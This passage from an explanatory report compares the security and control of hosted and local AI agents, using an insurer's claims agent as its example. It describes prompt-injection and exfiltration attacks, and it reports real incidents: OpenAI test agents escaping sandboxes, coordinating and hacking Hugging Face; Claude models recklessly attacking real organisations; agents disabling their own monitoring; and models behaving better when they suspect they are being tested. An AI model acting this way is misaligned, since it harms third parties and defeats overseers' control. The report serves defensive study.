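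Pogorelec points out that Anthropic promises this protection only for MCP tools and "supported API calls", and advises customers to check any other service before the agent uses it. A vault protects the credential, but not what it gives access to. A forged clinic letter could not make the agent reveal the database token, but it might still persuade the agent to look up a different policyholder, and the proxy would carry out that query with the correct token.

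### Moving the sandbox to the customer

Because the loop only needs to send a request and receive text, the sandbox can run in the customer's own network. Anthropic has offered such self-hosted sandboxes since 19 May 2026. When the insurer's worker picks up a session from Anthropic's queue, it first downloads the agent's saved notes and skills (reusable instructions).

If the worker is offline, Anthropic keeps the session in the queue until it returns. The claim takes longer, but it does not fail.

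Anthropic keeps the originals of the skills and notes, along with the model, the loop and the session log. In *New in Claude Managed Agents* (the earlier post with that title, not the one on placeholders), Anthropic promised that with self-hosted sandboxes "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter. The files as a whole do stay there, but whatever the agent reads from them still goes to the model.

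Anthropic's built-in web search and page-fetching tools are another exception. They run on Anthropic's servers even when the sandbox does not, so the insurer's firewall doesn't affect them. Anthropic says the customer has to restrict them separately in the agent's settings.

Self-hosting also brings back some of the problems Anthropic had solved. The worker has its own key to the queue. The insurer must keep its more powerful Anthropic key off that machine, because the agent's tools could read it there. Anthropic can't attach files or GitHub repositories to these sessions, so the insurer has to put each scanned claim into the sandbox itself. If a sandbox crashes, the insurer's systems have to replace it.

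Customers that do not want to do all this themselves can hire a company such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel to run the sandbox. Anthropic still calls this a self-hosted sandbox, although the machine may belong to another provider. An insurer that wants to keep claims in its own building should therefore check who owns the computers before relying on the label.

### Reaching private systems through a tunnel

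A customer can also keep the sandbox at Anthropic and give the agent access to selected systems in the customer's own network. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes the two programs that the customer runs to do this. One, cloudflared, opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic. The other, a proxy from Anthropic, passes each request to the right MCP server. As with a self-hosted sandbox, the customer's firewall does not have to accept incoming connections.

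Anthropic encrypts the requests all the way to the proxy, and only the customer has the key to decrypt them. Cloudflare can't read the queries or the answers, but it can see when the insurer's agent uses the tunnel, how much data passes through and which internet address the connection comes from. Anthropic still receives the answers in readable form.

The tunnel does not give the agent permission to use the database. The insurer still has to set up a login for each MCP server and limit what the server can reach. It also has to protect the keys to the tunnel and inform Anthropic if it suspects a break-in. Anthropic makes sure an agent can use only its own organisation's tunnels.

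Tunnels were still a research preview in late November 2026, with no promise about uptime or support. Anthropic can change or discontinue them at any time, and Cloudflare does not guarantee the connection either. An insurer with legal deadlines for deciding claims would need another way to query its database. For example, it could host the sandbox itself and let the worker query the database directly.

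OpenAI's similar product, *Secure MCP Tunnel*, uses a program inside the customer's network that repeatedly checks OpenAI for new requests over an outgoing connection. The program passes them to the MCP server and sends back the answers.

Customers in the private beta of fully self-hosted Managed Agents take over the loop and the log too. They run a server, the workers and a PostgreSQL database that stores the sessions. A crashed loop can then recover only if that database is intact, so the customer needs backups. If Anthropic supplies the model directly, it still receives some information about the sessions. Vonk found that each request carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, and that customers can't switch them off. The identifiers contain no names or content, but they show when the customer's server created them. They are absent if the customer gets Claude through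 another company.

### How other services divide the work

On Amazon's AgentCore, AWS gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor share, memory and files. When the session ends, AWS shuts down the machine and clears its memory. This keeps customers' sessions apart. The customer's loop also runs inside the microVM, as it did in Anthropic's first version, so if the machine fails, the agent can continue only from what the customer has saved elsewhere.

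Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists several ways to save files on AgentCore. One is a storage feature, still in preview, that keeps a session's files while the session is stopped. Customers can also connect storage that several agents share. These options can make an agent on AgentCore as durable as one on Managed Agents, but the customer has to choose and configure them.

By default, AWS stops a microVM after 15 minutes without activity. An agent waiting for a long calculation can look idle, so the customer's code has to report to AWS that the agent is still working. Customers can change the 15-minute limit, but a microVM can't run for longer than eight hours.

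For longer jobs, Amazon offers the 14-day sessions it introduced in August. These run on larger servers that AWS maintains in the customer's own AWS account. According to AWS, several agents can share a session on one of these servers. Sharing makes it easier for them to exchange files, but they are no longer isolated from each other in separate virtual machines.

Microsoft's hosted agents in Foundry have a permanent home directory and file storage, which the service restores after a pause or restart (InfoQ, 2026). Customers who want an agent to keep its files from one day to the next therefore have less to set up than with a basic AgentCore microVM.

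OpenAI's service is closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a public beta on 10 September in which OpenAI runs the Codex loop and the customer chooses where the sandbox runs. OpenAI stores the session and handles recovery wherever the sandbox runs, so self-hosting the sandbox does not change where the session is stored. Customers who need a commitment about the storage region can currently get one only for the United States.

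OpenAI can delete a sandbox that shows no activity and sends no signal for an hour. Files in the output folder survive because the service copies them when the agent completes a turn. The insurer's finished letter would be safe, but a draft the agent was still writing would not have been copied. The handler would have to start a new session and supply the scanned claim again.

| Service | What separates sessions | Time limits | Who holds the state |
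|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Managed Agents, standard form | A container for each session | Designed for tasks of minutes or hours; idle sessions can resume | Anthropic |
| Amazon AgentCore, microVMs | A microVM for each session | 8 hours; by default, 15 minutes without activity | The microVM while it runs, then any storage the customer has set up |
| Amazon AgentCore, runtime instances | Servers in the customer's account; agents can share a session | 14 days | The customer's AWS account |
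| Microsoft Foundry hosted agents | A virtual machine for each session | Sessions can resume after a pause or restart | Microsoft |
| OpenAI Agents API, hosted sandbox | A separate workspace for each session | OpenAI can delete a sandbox after an hour without activity or signals | OpenAI |

The time limits are not directly comparable, because Amazon's eight hours apply to one continuous run of a machine, whereas a session at Anthropic or OpenAI can outlast its sandbox. None of these limits is likely to matter for the insurer, whose claims take minutes. Who holds the state matters more, because that determines how much the insurer has to rebuild after a crash and how easily it can change providers.

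Managed Agents drew criticism on this point soon after its launch. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Managed Agents to Simplify AI Agent Deployment* quotes Weilun Chen, a company founder, who wanted an open standard for the record of an agent's steps and instead saw "a lock in into their SDK and their format" (an SDK is a provider's toolkit for developers). Customers can now export the session log through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring data, as Pogorelec notes. The insurer can then keep its own record of what the agent did. But another company's loop could not simply continue from that record, because it would also need compatible tools and a copy of the sandbox. With short claims, the insurer could let open sessions finish before switching. An agent that has been working for days, or that relies on months of saved notes, would be much harder to move.

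## Does running on a server limit the harm an agent can do?

Suppose a forged clinic letter causes the insurer's agent to collect other people's diagnoses and send them to a stranger. If the agent runs on a claims handler's laptop with the handler's privileges, it may be able to search old claims in the downloads folder, open the handler's email and use every website where the handler is logged in. In a fresh sandbox on a server, it can reach only one scanned claim, the policy database and whatever else the insurer has chosen to connect. The model may follow the letter's instructions in both cases, but on the server it has access to less data and fewer ways to send it out.

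This advantage comes from the sandbox and the narrow permissions, which running on a server does not guarantee. In July 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's server sandboxes and broke into another company.

### What a fault in a local agent exposes

Abdollahi and colleagues note that agents on personal devices mostly rely on the operating system's ordinary separation between programs. OpenClaw shows how many vulnerabilities such an agent can have. Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories (public notices of a vulnerability) that the project issued between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. They could recover the faulty source code for 446, of which 12 were rated "critical" and 134 "high".

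The largest group, 77 advisories, described ways to bypass permission checks. Another 31 described faults that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 described faults that let outside text become part of a command that the computer then ran. Some of these faults don't depend on the model making a mistake. In one case, OpenClaw copied a folder's name into the model's standing instructions, so whoever chose the name could add an instruction.

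Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic code scanners could find such faults. They wrote new rules based on the 229 advisories from before April and tried them on the 217 later ones. The new rules raised the share of later faults caught from 21.7 to 66.8 percent for Semgrep and from 13.8 to 75.1 percent for CodeQL, two widely used scanners. The test was generous, because any warning in a file that the developers later repaired counted as a success. On the full OpenClaw code of June 2026, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings with the new rules. One reviewer checked 50 of these and found that only six matched the fault the rule described.

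The audit covered only one program and only faults that people had already reported. OpenClaw's popularity probably attracts people who look for faults, which would raise the count. Zhang and colleagues did not audit a hosted agent. A hosted agent's loop also has to read model output and start tools, so it may well contain similar mistakes. But OpenClaw has no internal barriers, so even a small mistake can expose everything its owner can reach.

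Owners can avoid this by putting a local agent in a sandbox. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) shows how to run OpenClaw and two other agents in the kind of sandbox that servers use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two ready-made sandboxes. Claude Code's local sandbox lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared.

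A strict sandbox also blocks the agent's access to the downloads folder and the logged-in browser, which Haldar counted among the main attractions of a local agent. And the sandbox has to be active before any untrusted code runs. Researchers reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

### How servers keep agents apart

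A server that runs agents for many customers has to protect them from one another. The simplest barrier is a container. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A bug in the kernel therefore affects every container (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

Programs use system calls to have the kernel carry out tasks such as opening a file. A filter can block the calls an agent doesn't need. gVisor goes further by placing a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes using it in healthcare to keep a manipulated agent away from other containers and the host. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* reports that Managed Agents also relied on gVisor in April 2026. The agent's code had full administrator rights inside the sandbox, and Anthropic had deliberately left containment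 to gVisor.

A microVM has its own kernel, so to reach the host, an attacker would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon uses a microVM system called Firecracker for several cloud services, and the sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use it, according to *SideKernel* (2026). That paper applies the same idea to coding agents on Macs.

Even microVMs may not be enough for very capable agents. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that escaped from both containers and virtual machines. Its prototype runs the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and the software that checks the agent's file and network requests in another. The design assumes the agent has taken over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel. Even then, the agent can't change the rules for those checks or the log, as long as the hardware, its built-in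 software and the second virtual machine remain sound.

| Boundary | What it stops | What can defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Ordinary access to other sessions' files and programs | A bug in the shared kernel | Start-up time, which matters for very short jobs |
| gVisor | Direct use of the host's kernel | A bug in gVisor | 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection; reading files in sequence is 20 to 40 percent slower (*Caging the Agents*) |
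| MicroVM | Attacks through a kernel shared with other customers | A bug in the software that runs the virtual machine | Start-up in the low hundreds of milliseconds (*Tracekit Box*) |
| Airlock's paired machines | Tampering with rules and logs by an agent that controls its own machine | A fault in the second machine, the hardware or its built-in software | Under 15 percent for file access and short messages; network bandwidth falls by half or more (Abdollahi and colleagues) |

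For most agents these delays are small. *Caging the Agents* puts the wait for a model's reply at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so a few more milliseconds per connection hardly matter. Delays matter more when an agent runs many short programs. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds. If a new microVM takes 200 milliseconds to start, starting it takes four times as long as running the script. The insurer's claims take minutes to process, so it has little reason to choose a weaker barrier to save time.

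### Limiting where the agent can send data

Egress rules limit which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. They still work if the model has been fooled, as happened in a test at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps, along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed those instructions in 24 of 25 attempts.

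The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, such as blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of reach. A hosted sandbox usually starts without the user's personal credentials, but the customer has to check its network rules.

Data can also leak through an approved address. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so its rules for outgoing traffic allowed them. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic. Anthropic now assumes that approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there, and the sandbox lets through only those requests to Anthropic that carry its own session's token.

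The failure was in a network filter that Anthropic had built itself, not in gVisor or the virtual machine software. Cowork runs on the user's desktop, but a hosted agent could leak data in the same way. If the insurer approves a file-sharing site because clinics send documents through it, the agent may be able to upload documents to anyone's account there.

### Harm within the agent's permissions

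Even in a perfect sandbox, the insurer's agent could misread a bill or look up the wrong policyholder. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of authorised services from Airlock's guarantees. Narrower permissions help limit the damage. An agent with read-only access to the policy database cannot delete it, and the insurer's agent cannot send letters itself.

Prompt injection can arrive through any service the agent reads. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes a malware check but still delivers a document with hidden instructions. Training makes these attacks less likely to succeed. In one test against Claude Opus 4.7, they succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. The insurer accepts documents from anyone who files a claim, so an attacker can keep trying.

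Connected services create a further problem for hosted agents, because the owner of a remote tool can change it at any time after the customer has approved it. A customer can inspect a tool installed on its own machine and stay on that version.

A single injection can have lasting effects if it puts a false instruction into the notes that the insurer's agent reads at the start of every session. The instruction may then affect every later claim, and a fresh sandbox doesn't help because the service loads the same notes into it. On a laptop, the damage might be limited to one handler's work, but a hosted agent shared by the whole department would repeat the mistake for everyone.

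### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products and ran each attempt in a separate sandbox without open internet access. But the agents could install software through an internal package service that could reach the internet.

About 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages through shared infrastructure, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

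OpenAI traced much of the activity to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of source code. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

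The sandboxes were separate, but they all depended on the same package service, which was supposed to make the environment safer. Until early July, many also used the same credential for it. Two agents broke out of their sandbox and took control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, but it got there through the package service.

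OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, when a team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised package service offline, and two days later it resumed testing with a repaired version. It learned of the break-in at Hugging Face only about a week after it happened, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised.

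Afterwards OpenAI required microVMs throughout this research environment, initially blocked all outgoing connections and removed the package service. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". OpenAI's main security lesson is that each protection needs independent backups, so that one failure can't open the whole system.

This account of the security failure comes mostly from OpenAI. METR's team spent six days at the company and studied the agents' behaviour, but did not verify OpenAI's technical report. The team also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

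The test was also far from ordinary use. OpenAI repeated it with ChatGPT's usual loop and instructions and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A customer's agent is therefore much less likely to try to escape than the models in the original test. But a sandbox is meant to contain a model that behaves unexpectedly, and the one in that test failed to do so.

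### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Across the four incidents, the models gained access in seven runs.

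Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, so the agents could reach real systems without breaking out. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

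Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, was more critical of Claude. It concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent.

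Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. That required someone to test the connection before the agents started, instead of relying on the description of the environment. Isolation was not an option in a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

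### Many small exposures or a few large ones?

One argument for hosting is that a provider employs specialists and can repair a fault for all its customers at once. OpenAI changed its whole research environment within days of discovering the break-in. OpenClaw's developers can fix a vulnerability, but each owner then has to install the new version. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that were exposed on the internet and let outsiders run code.

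But a provider's faults can also reach all its customers at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 companies run their own agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, about 100 companies suffer one every year. Now suppose all 10,000 use one provider, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that exposes them all. The average is still 100 breaches a year, but any given year has a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 10,000.

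Each company faces the same risk whether or not it uses the popular provider, so it has no reason of its own to avoid it. Sharing a provider is worse for a country, because its insurers and hospitals might all be affected in the same week. If the provider is ten times safer than its customers would be on their own, the average falls to 10 breaches a year, but they could still all be affected at once.

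The incidents of 2026 show how shared parts create such risks. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a package service, and all four of Anthropic's incidents involved tests from one supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* linked breaches at three AI companies to a single vendor, and called this a supply-chain problem "rather than four independent model failures". Anthropic also criticised its own models, which suggests that both the supply chain and the models were at fault.

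Local agents also share some weaknesses. Every copy of the same OpenClaw version has the same faults, and one popular malicious add-on could compromise many laptops. Zhang and colleagues cite the discovery of more than 300 malicious add-ons, called skills, on public marketplaces. However, an attacker who exploits a fault in OpenClaw itself still has to reach each machine.

None of these incidents involved a hosted customer's agent breaking through to another customer's data. The closest was at Modal, a cloud company that also runs sandboxes for agents. OpenAI's agents took over an application that a Modal customer had left open without a login, but Modal confirmed that the barriers between its customers had held. One case is weak evidence of how often such barriers fail. Comparing local and hosted agents fairly would require breach rates for agents that do similar work, which neither Zhang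 and colleagues nor the investigators of the 2026 incidents measured.

Hosting is still the safer choice for the insurer if the alternative is an agent with all of a handler's privileges. Its advantage over a well-sandboxed local agent is much smaller, and a hosted agent with open internet access and access to the whole policy database could be worse. A self-hosted sandbox would separate the insurer's tools from those of other customers, but the insurer would have to maintain the barriers itself. The most useful measure against the forged clinic letter, wherever the agent runs, is to let each session query only the records of the policyholder whose claim it is processing.

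## What can the operator of a hosted agent see, forbid and stop?

An operator can control an agent in several ways, and software outside the model enforces most of them. If the insurer wants to confine each session to one policyholder's records, it can write that rule into the agent's instructions. The model will usually comply, but a forged clinic letter might lead it to make an exception. If the insurer instead sets up its MCP server to refuse every other policy number, a query for another policyholder's records fails even if the letter misleads the model. With a hosted agent, much of the software that enforces such controls belongs to the provider.

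The table lists the controls in the order they act. The hosted example is Anthropic's Managed Agents and the local one is Claude Code.

| Control | What enforces it | Who holds it (hosted) | Who holds it (local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing outside the model | Operator | Operator and user |
| Permissions | The provider's server, or the operator's software for its own tools | Operator, within limits the provider sets | User, within rules the operator distributes |
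| Approval of single actions | The provider's server, which pauses the session | Anyone the operator's software asks | User |
| Spending cap | The provider's platform | Operator | Whoever pays for the model |
| Live monitoring | Nothing, until a person or program reacts | Operator's developers and administrators | User |
| Interruption | The agent loop | Operator | User |
| Reconstruction from the log | The agent loop, which writes the log | Provider stores it; operator reads and deletes it | User, and in some companies also the administrators |

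### Permissions set in advance

The operator's strictest control is to leave a tool out. If the insurer's agent has no tool for sending letters, no instruction can make it send one. For the tools the agent does have, Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings. Under `always_allow` a tool runs without confirmation, under `always_ask` the session waits for approval, and under `auto` Anthropic's server evaluates each call separately.

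The agent's built-in tools, including its command line, run without confirmation unless the operator changes the setting. Tools from MCP servers need approval by default, so a function that the server's owner adds later can't run unnoticed. The agent reaches the insurer's policy database through an MCP server, so by default a person would have to approve every query. The insurer would probably let queries run without approval and keep the approval step for anything that changes a record.

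With `auto`, the provider's server assesses each call based on the tool, the input, the agent's earlier calls and what the operator has asked for. It runs the calls it classifies as safe, refuses those it classifies as high-risk and refers the rest to the operator. The operator can't overrule a refusal. Anthropic does not explain how the server identifies dangerous calls or how often it misclassifies them. The setting is off unless the operator turns it on.

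Judging calls by what the operator wants creates a weakness, because the server treats every message sent in the user's name as evidence of those wishes. It ignores anything in tool results or web pages, so a forged clinic letter that the agent opens with a tool can't justify a query. But the letter can justify one if the insurer's software copies its text into the opening message. Anthropic warns of this and recommends `always_ask` for any tool that an untrusted person should not be able to trigger.

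These settings don't cover tools that run in the operator's own software. The agent can only request such a tool, and the operator's program decides whether to run it. Qoder, another provider of hosted agents, describes the same arrangement in its *Permission policies*. An insurer that builds its letter-sending function this way has to write the checks itself, but no provider can loosen them.

A running session keeps the permissions it started with. If the insurer discovers a mistake in its rules, the correction applies only to new sessions, and somebody has to stop the old ones. A correction can take effect sooner in a local agent. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a changed rule applies from the agent's next tool call.

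On a laptop, the user can also change many of the rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a company can distribute Claude Code settings to all its developers, who can then add their own. Docker keeps the general rules for its agents in a file on the user's computer and recommends them as personal guardrails. Such rules can restrict the model firmly. In the toolkit for building agents on Claude Code's loop, a ban applies even in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The rules are less effective against a user who wants to get round them. A claims handler who uses a hosted agent, by contrast, normally has no access to its configuration.

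### Rules at run time: the example of Agentao

Anthropic tells operators the outcome of each `auto` decision but not the rules behind it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) publishes the full rules for its system, an open-source agent loop that a company can build into its own software. The three researchers work at institutions of China's Ministry of Public Security. In Agentao, the model can only propose an action, and the code then allows it, denies it or refers it to a person.

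Agentao applies its checks in order, and the first match decides. It first blocks anything that fails a set of fixed safety checks. In read-only mode, it then blocks every tool that can change something. After that, it applies the prohibitions for the particular run, the operator's own rules and the general rules of the chosen mode, in that order. A broad permission from the operator therefore can't override a specific prohibition for that run.

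If no rule matches a tool call, Agentao requires a person's confirmation only if the tool's description calls for it, and otherwise allows the call. A tool whose author forgot to ask for confirmation would therefore run without it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on accurate tool descriptions. After a refusal, Agentao instructs the model not to try to get the same result another way, but this is again only an instruction.

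In the first of three cases that illustrate the system, a customer support agent may send a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Software enforces the threshold, but the model supplies the confidence figure in its request, and a manipulated model could supply 0.95. A safer rule for the insurer would use a number from its own database, such as the amount of the bill.

In the second case, an agent analyses data inside a restricted folder. In the third, a scheduled job writes a daily summary with nobody present to approve its actions. The operator fixes the tools and the maximum number of steps beforehand, and the agent has to finish with a line in a set format. If it doesn't, the run counts as a failure and the scheduler can alert someone.

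These cases show how an operator could write such rules, but Jin and colleagues did not measure how often Agentao decides correctly, how much it slows an agent down or how it compares with other loops.

### Approving single actions

When a call on Managed Agents needs approval, the platform pauses the session and identifies the blocked call. The operator's software answers "allow" or "deny" and can add a reason, which the model receives. The session waits indefinitely for this answer, so an approval request that comes up on Friday evening could hold up a claim until Monday.

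The server enforces the pause but can't verify that a person gave the answer. One code sample in Anthropic's *Session event stream* approves every pending call automatically. It is only meant to show programmers how to reply, but if an insurer copied it, its log would show approvals for calls that nobody had reviewed.

A local agent's approval prompt appears in front of the person at the keyboard, who usually knows what the agent is working on. Claude Code also offers the answer "Yes, don't ask again", which saves time and turns a single approval into a lasting permission.

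People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose the insurer handles 400 claims a day and, for each one, requires separate approvals for opening the scan, querying the database and saving the letter. At 20 seconds each, those 1,200 decisions would take one person 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests. It works better to have a handler check one finished letter per claim with the bill beside it, as the insurer already does. But even that check does little good if handlers have only a few seconds for each letter.

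### Limits on money and time

An operator can give a session a budget. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, the platform tracks the cost continuously and pauses the agent before its next model request once the total reaches the budget. No message can restart the session, so the operator has to raise or remove the budget.

The spending cap is approximate. A session can exceed it by the cost of the request in progress, and a command already running continues, because the session pauses only before the next call to the model. Anthropic also calculates the total at its public prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before spending that much.

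A budget also roughly limits how long an agent can run. A sample record in the documentation shows a session that cost $1.87 for 342.5 seconds of activity. At that rate, a $5 budget would last about 15 minutes. An agent waiting for a slow program costs much less per minute, so the same budget could last far longer. If the insurer wants a limit in minutes, it can run its own timer and interrupt the session when the time is up.

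### Watching an agent at work

The operator's software can receive a live stream of events from a hosted session, including each tool call, its result and the outcome of the permission check. Anthropic also offers a viewer that shows the full transcript, the model's written reasoning, failed tool calls, the cost so far and any changes to the agent's saved notes. Anthropic says only developers and administrators can open the viewer, so a claims handler sees only what the insurer's own application displays.

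Monitoring alone does not stop anything, but companies can use inference hooks to block prompts in chat, Cowork and Claude Code. The hooks first send every prompt to a server that the company or its security supplier runs, and that server allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, presents this as a way to keep sensitive material from reaching Claude. The operator has this control even when the agent runs on an employee's laptop.

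After test agents operated by the UK AI Security Institute acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest tests. It added real-time monitoring and made other changes before resuming most of its testing around 1 October (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Few operators have enough staff to read every event. A simple claim produces about a dozen, so the insurer's 400 claims a day would produce nearly 5,000. Many operators therefore have a second model review the agent's actions, a practice that *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes as common. How well it works is uncertain. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood". Several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are also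 weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A monitor is also useless if the agent can switch it off. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Hosting gives some protection, because the loop writes the session log outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't reach it. On a laptop without a sandbox, the agent may be able to edit its own session transcript. Neither arrangement protects the monitoring software if the operator gives the agent access to it.

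Operators need to watch an agent at work even if they tested it beforehand. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. If the insurer tests its agent on 50 obviously invented claims, good results may be weak evidence of how it will treat real ones. Old claims with the names changed would make a more realistic test.

### Stopping an agent

An operator can interrupt a hosted session at any time, but the agent may not stop at once. According to Anthropic, the model stops answering immediately, but the interruption can take longer to apply while a tool is running. If the tool is making a bank transfer, the money may already have left the account. An interruption also doesn't end open workflow runs, which are jobs with their own threads and can keep the session active.

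According to Anthropic, when several agents work together in one session, an interruption stops all of them unless the operator names a specific one. The platform then reports the same reason for stopping as when an agent finishes normally. The insurer's software therefore has to check the log for the interruption, or it might treat a half-finished claim as complete.

The operator can also correct an agent without stopping it, by sending a message that carries more weight than an ordinary user message. Anthropic suggests using such messages to revise constraints, among other things. But they are only instructions, and a model that has misinterpreted its task may misinterpret the correction too.

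A person running an agent on a laptop can stop it by closing the program or switching off the computer. The company's security team may not be able to do that, since it first has to find the laptop causing the trouble. With a hosted agent, one administrator can stop every session from one place, as long as the provider's service is working.

The insurer issued the access token for its policy database, so in an emergency it can also cancel that token without relying on the model or the provider. The agent may keep running, but its database queries will fail. Operators should practise this before they need it, because cancelling a token also cuts off any other programs that share it.

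### Working out what happened afterwards

Anthropic keeps a hosted session's history until the customer deletes it. For each tool call, the history includes the result of the permission check and usually the setting that produced it. If a policyholder complains, the insurer can find out which records the agent opened, which calls a person approved and which ones the server refused.

The provider can still see more than the operator. When the server refuses a call under `auto`, the operator gets a short code such as `high_risk`, but not the reasoning. The provider also runs its own checks for misuse and controls the machines that host the sandboxes. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of sandboxes, and a customer who could read only its own sessions would have struggled to recognise such a pattern. With a self-hosted sandbox, the operator can at least examine the machine that runs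 the tools.

Even a complete log of tool calls can miss effects that appear after the agent has finished. Suppose a forged letter gets the insurer's agent to save a small program in a shared folder, and another computer runs everything in that folder at midnight. The log shows that the agent wrote a file, but not what the program did, because the session ended hours before it ran.

AgentLoupe (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a monitoring tool that works in the kernel of the machine on which the agent runs. It reads the agent's traffic with the model before encryption and after decryption, and gives each exchange a number. Every process that the agent starts inherits the number. If one of these processes writes a file, the file gets the number too, and so does any program that later opens or runs it. Network connections also pass the number on. A new request to the model gets a new number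 with a reference to the old one, which helps keep a single number from spreading across the whole machine.

The researchers staged two attacks. In the first, an agent installed an hourly job that gave an outsider a command line on the machine. The system's scheduler started the job after the agent had exited, but AgentLoupe traced the outsider's connection back to the model exchange that had produced the job's program. In the second, one session planted a malicious instruction in AGENTS.md, and an independent session later read the file and carried it out. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

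To measure the slowdown, Bao and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, five times each. With AgentLoupe, it was 4.5 percent slower at studying a code base, 8.0 percent slower at writing a program and 7.7 percent slower at compiling one.

Two successful cases don't show how reliable the tool is. Bao and colleagues did not measure how often it links unrelated events or misses a real connection. They argue that an earlier tool, AgentSight, would have missed both attacks because it watches only the agent's own processes and looks for events that occur close together. This follows from how AgentSight works, but they compared the two tools only on speed and did not run AgentSight on the attacks.

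AgentLoupe also has to monitor model traffic and the tools' effects on the same machine. This works for a local agent or a loop on the operator's own server. On Anthropic's standard service, the insurer has no access to the kernel, and if it hosts the sandbox itself, the model calls still take place at Anthropic. Hosting reduces the problem, because a job left in a discarded sandbox never runs. But files in shared folders, source code and the agent's saved notes outlast the sandbox.

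### Administrators can read some local sessions too

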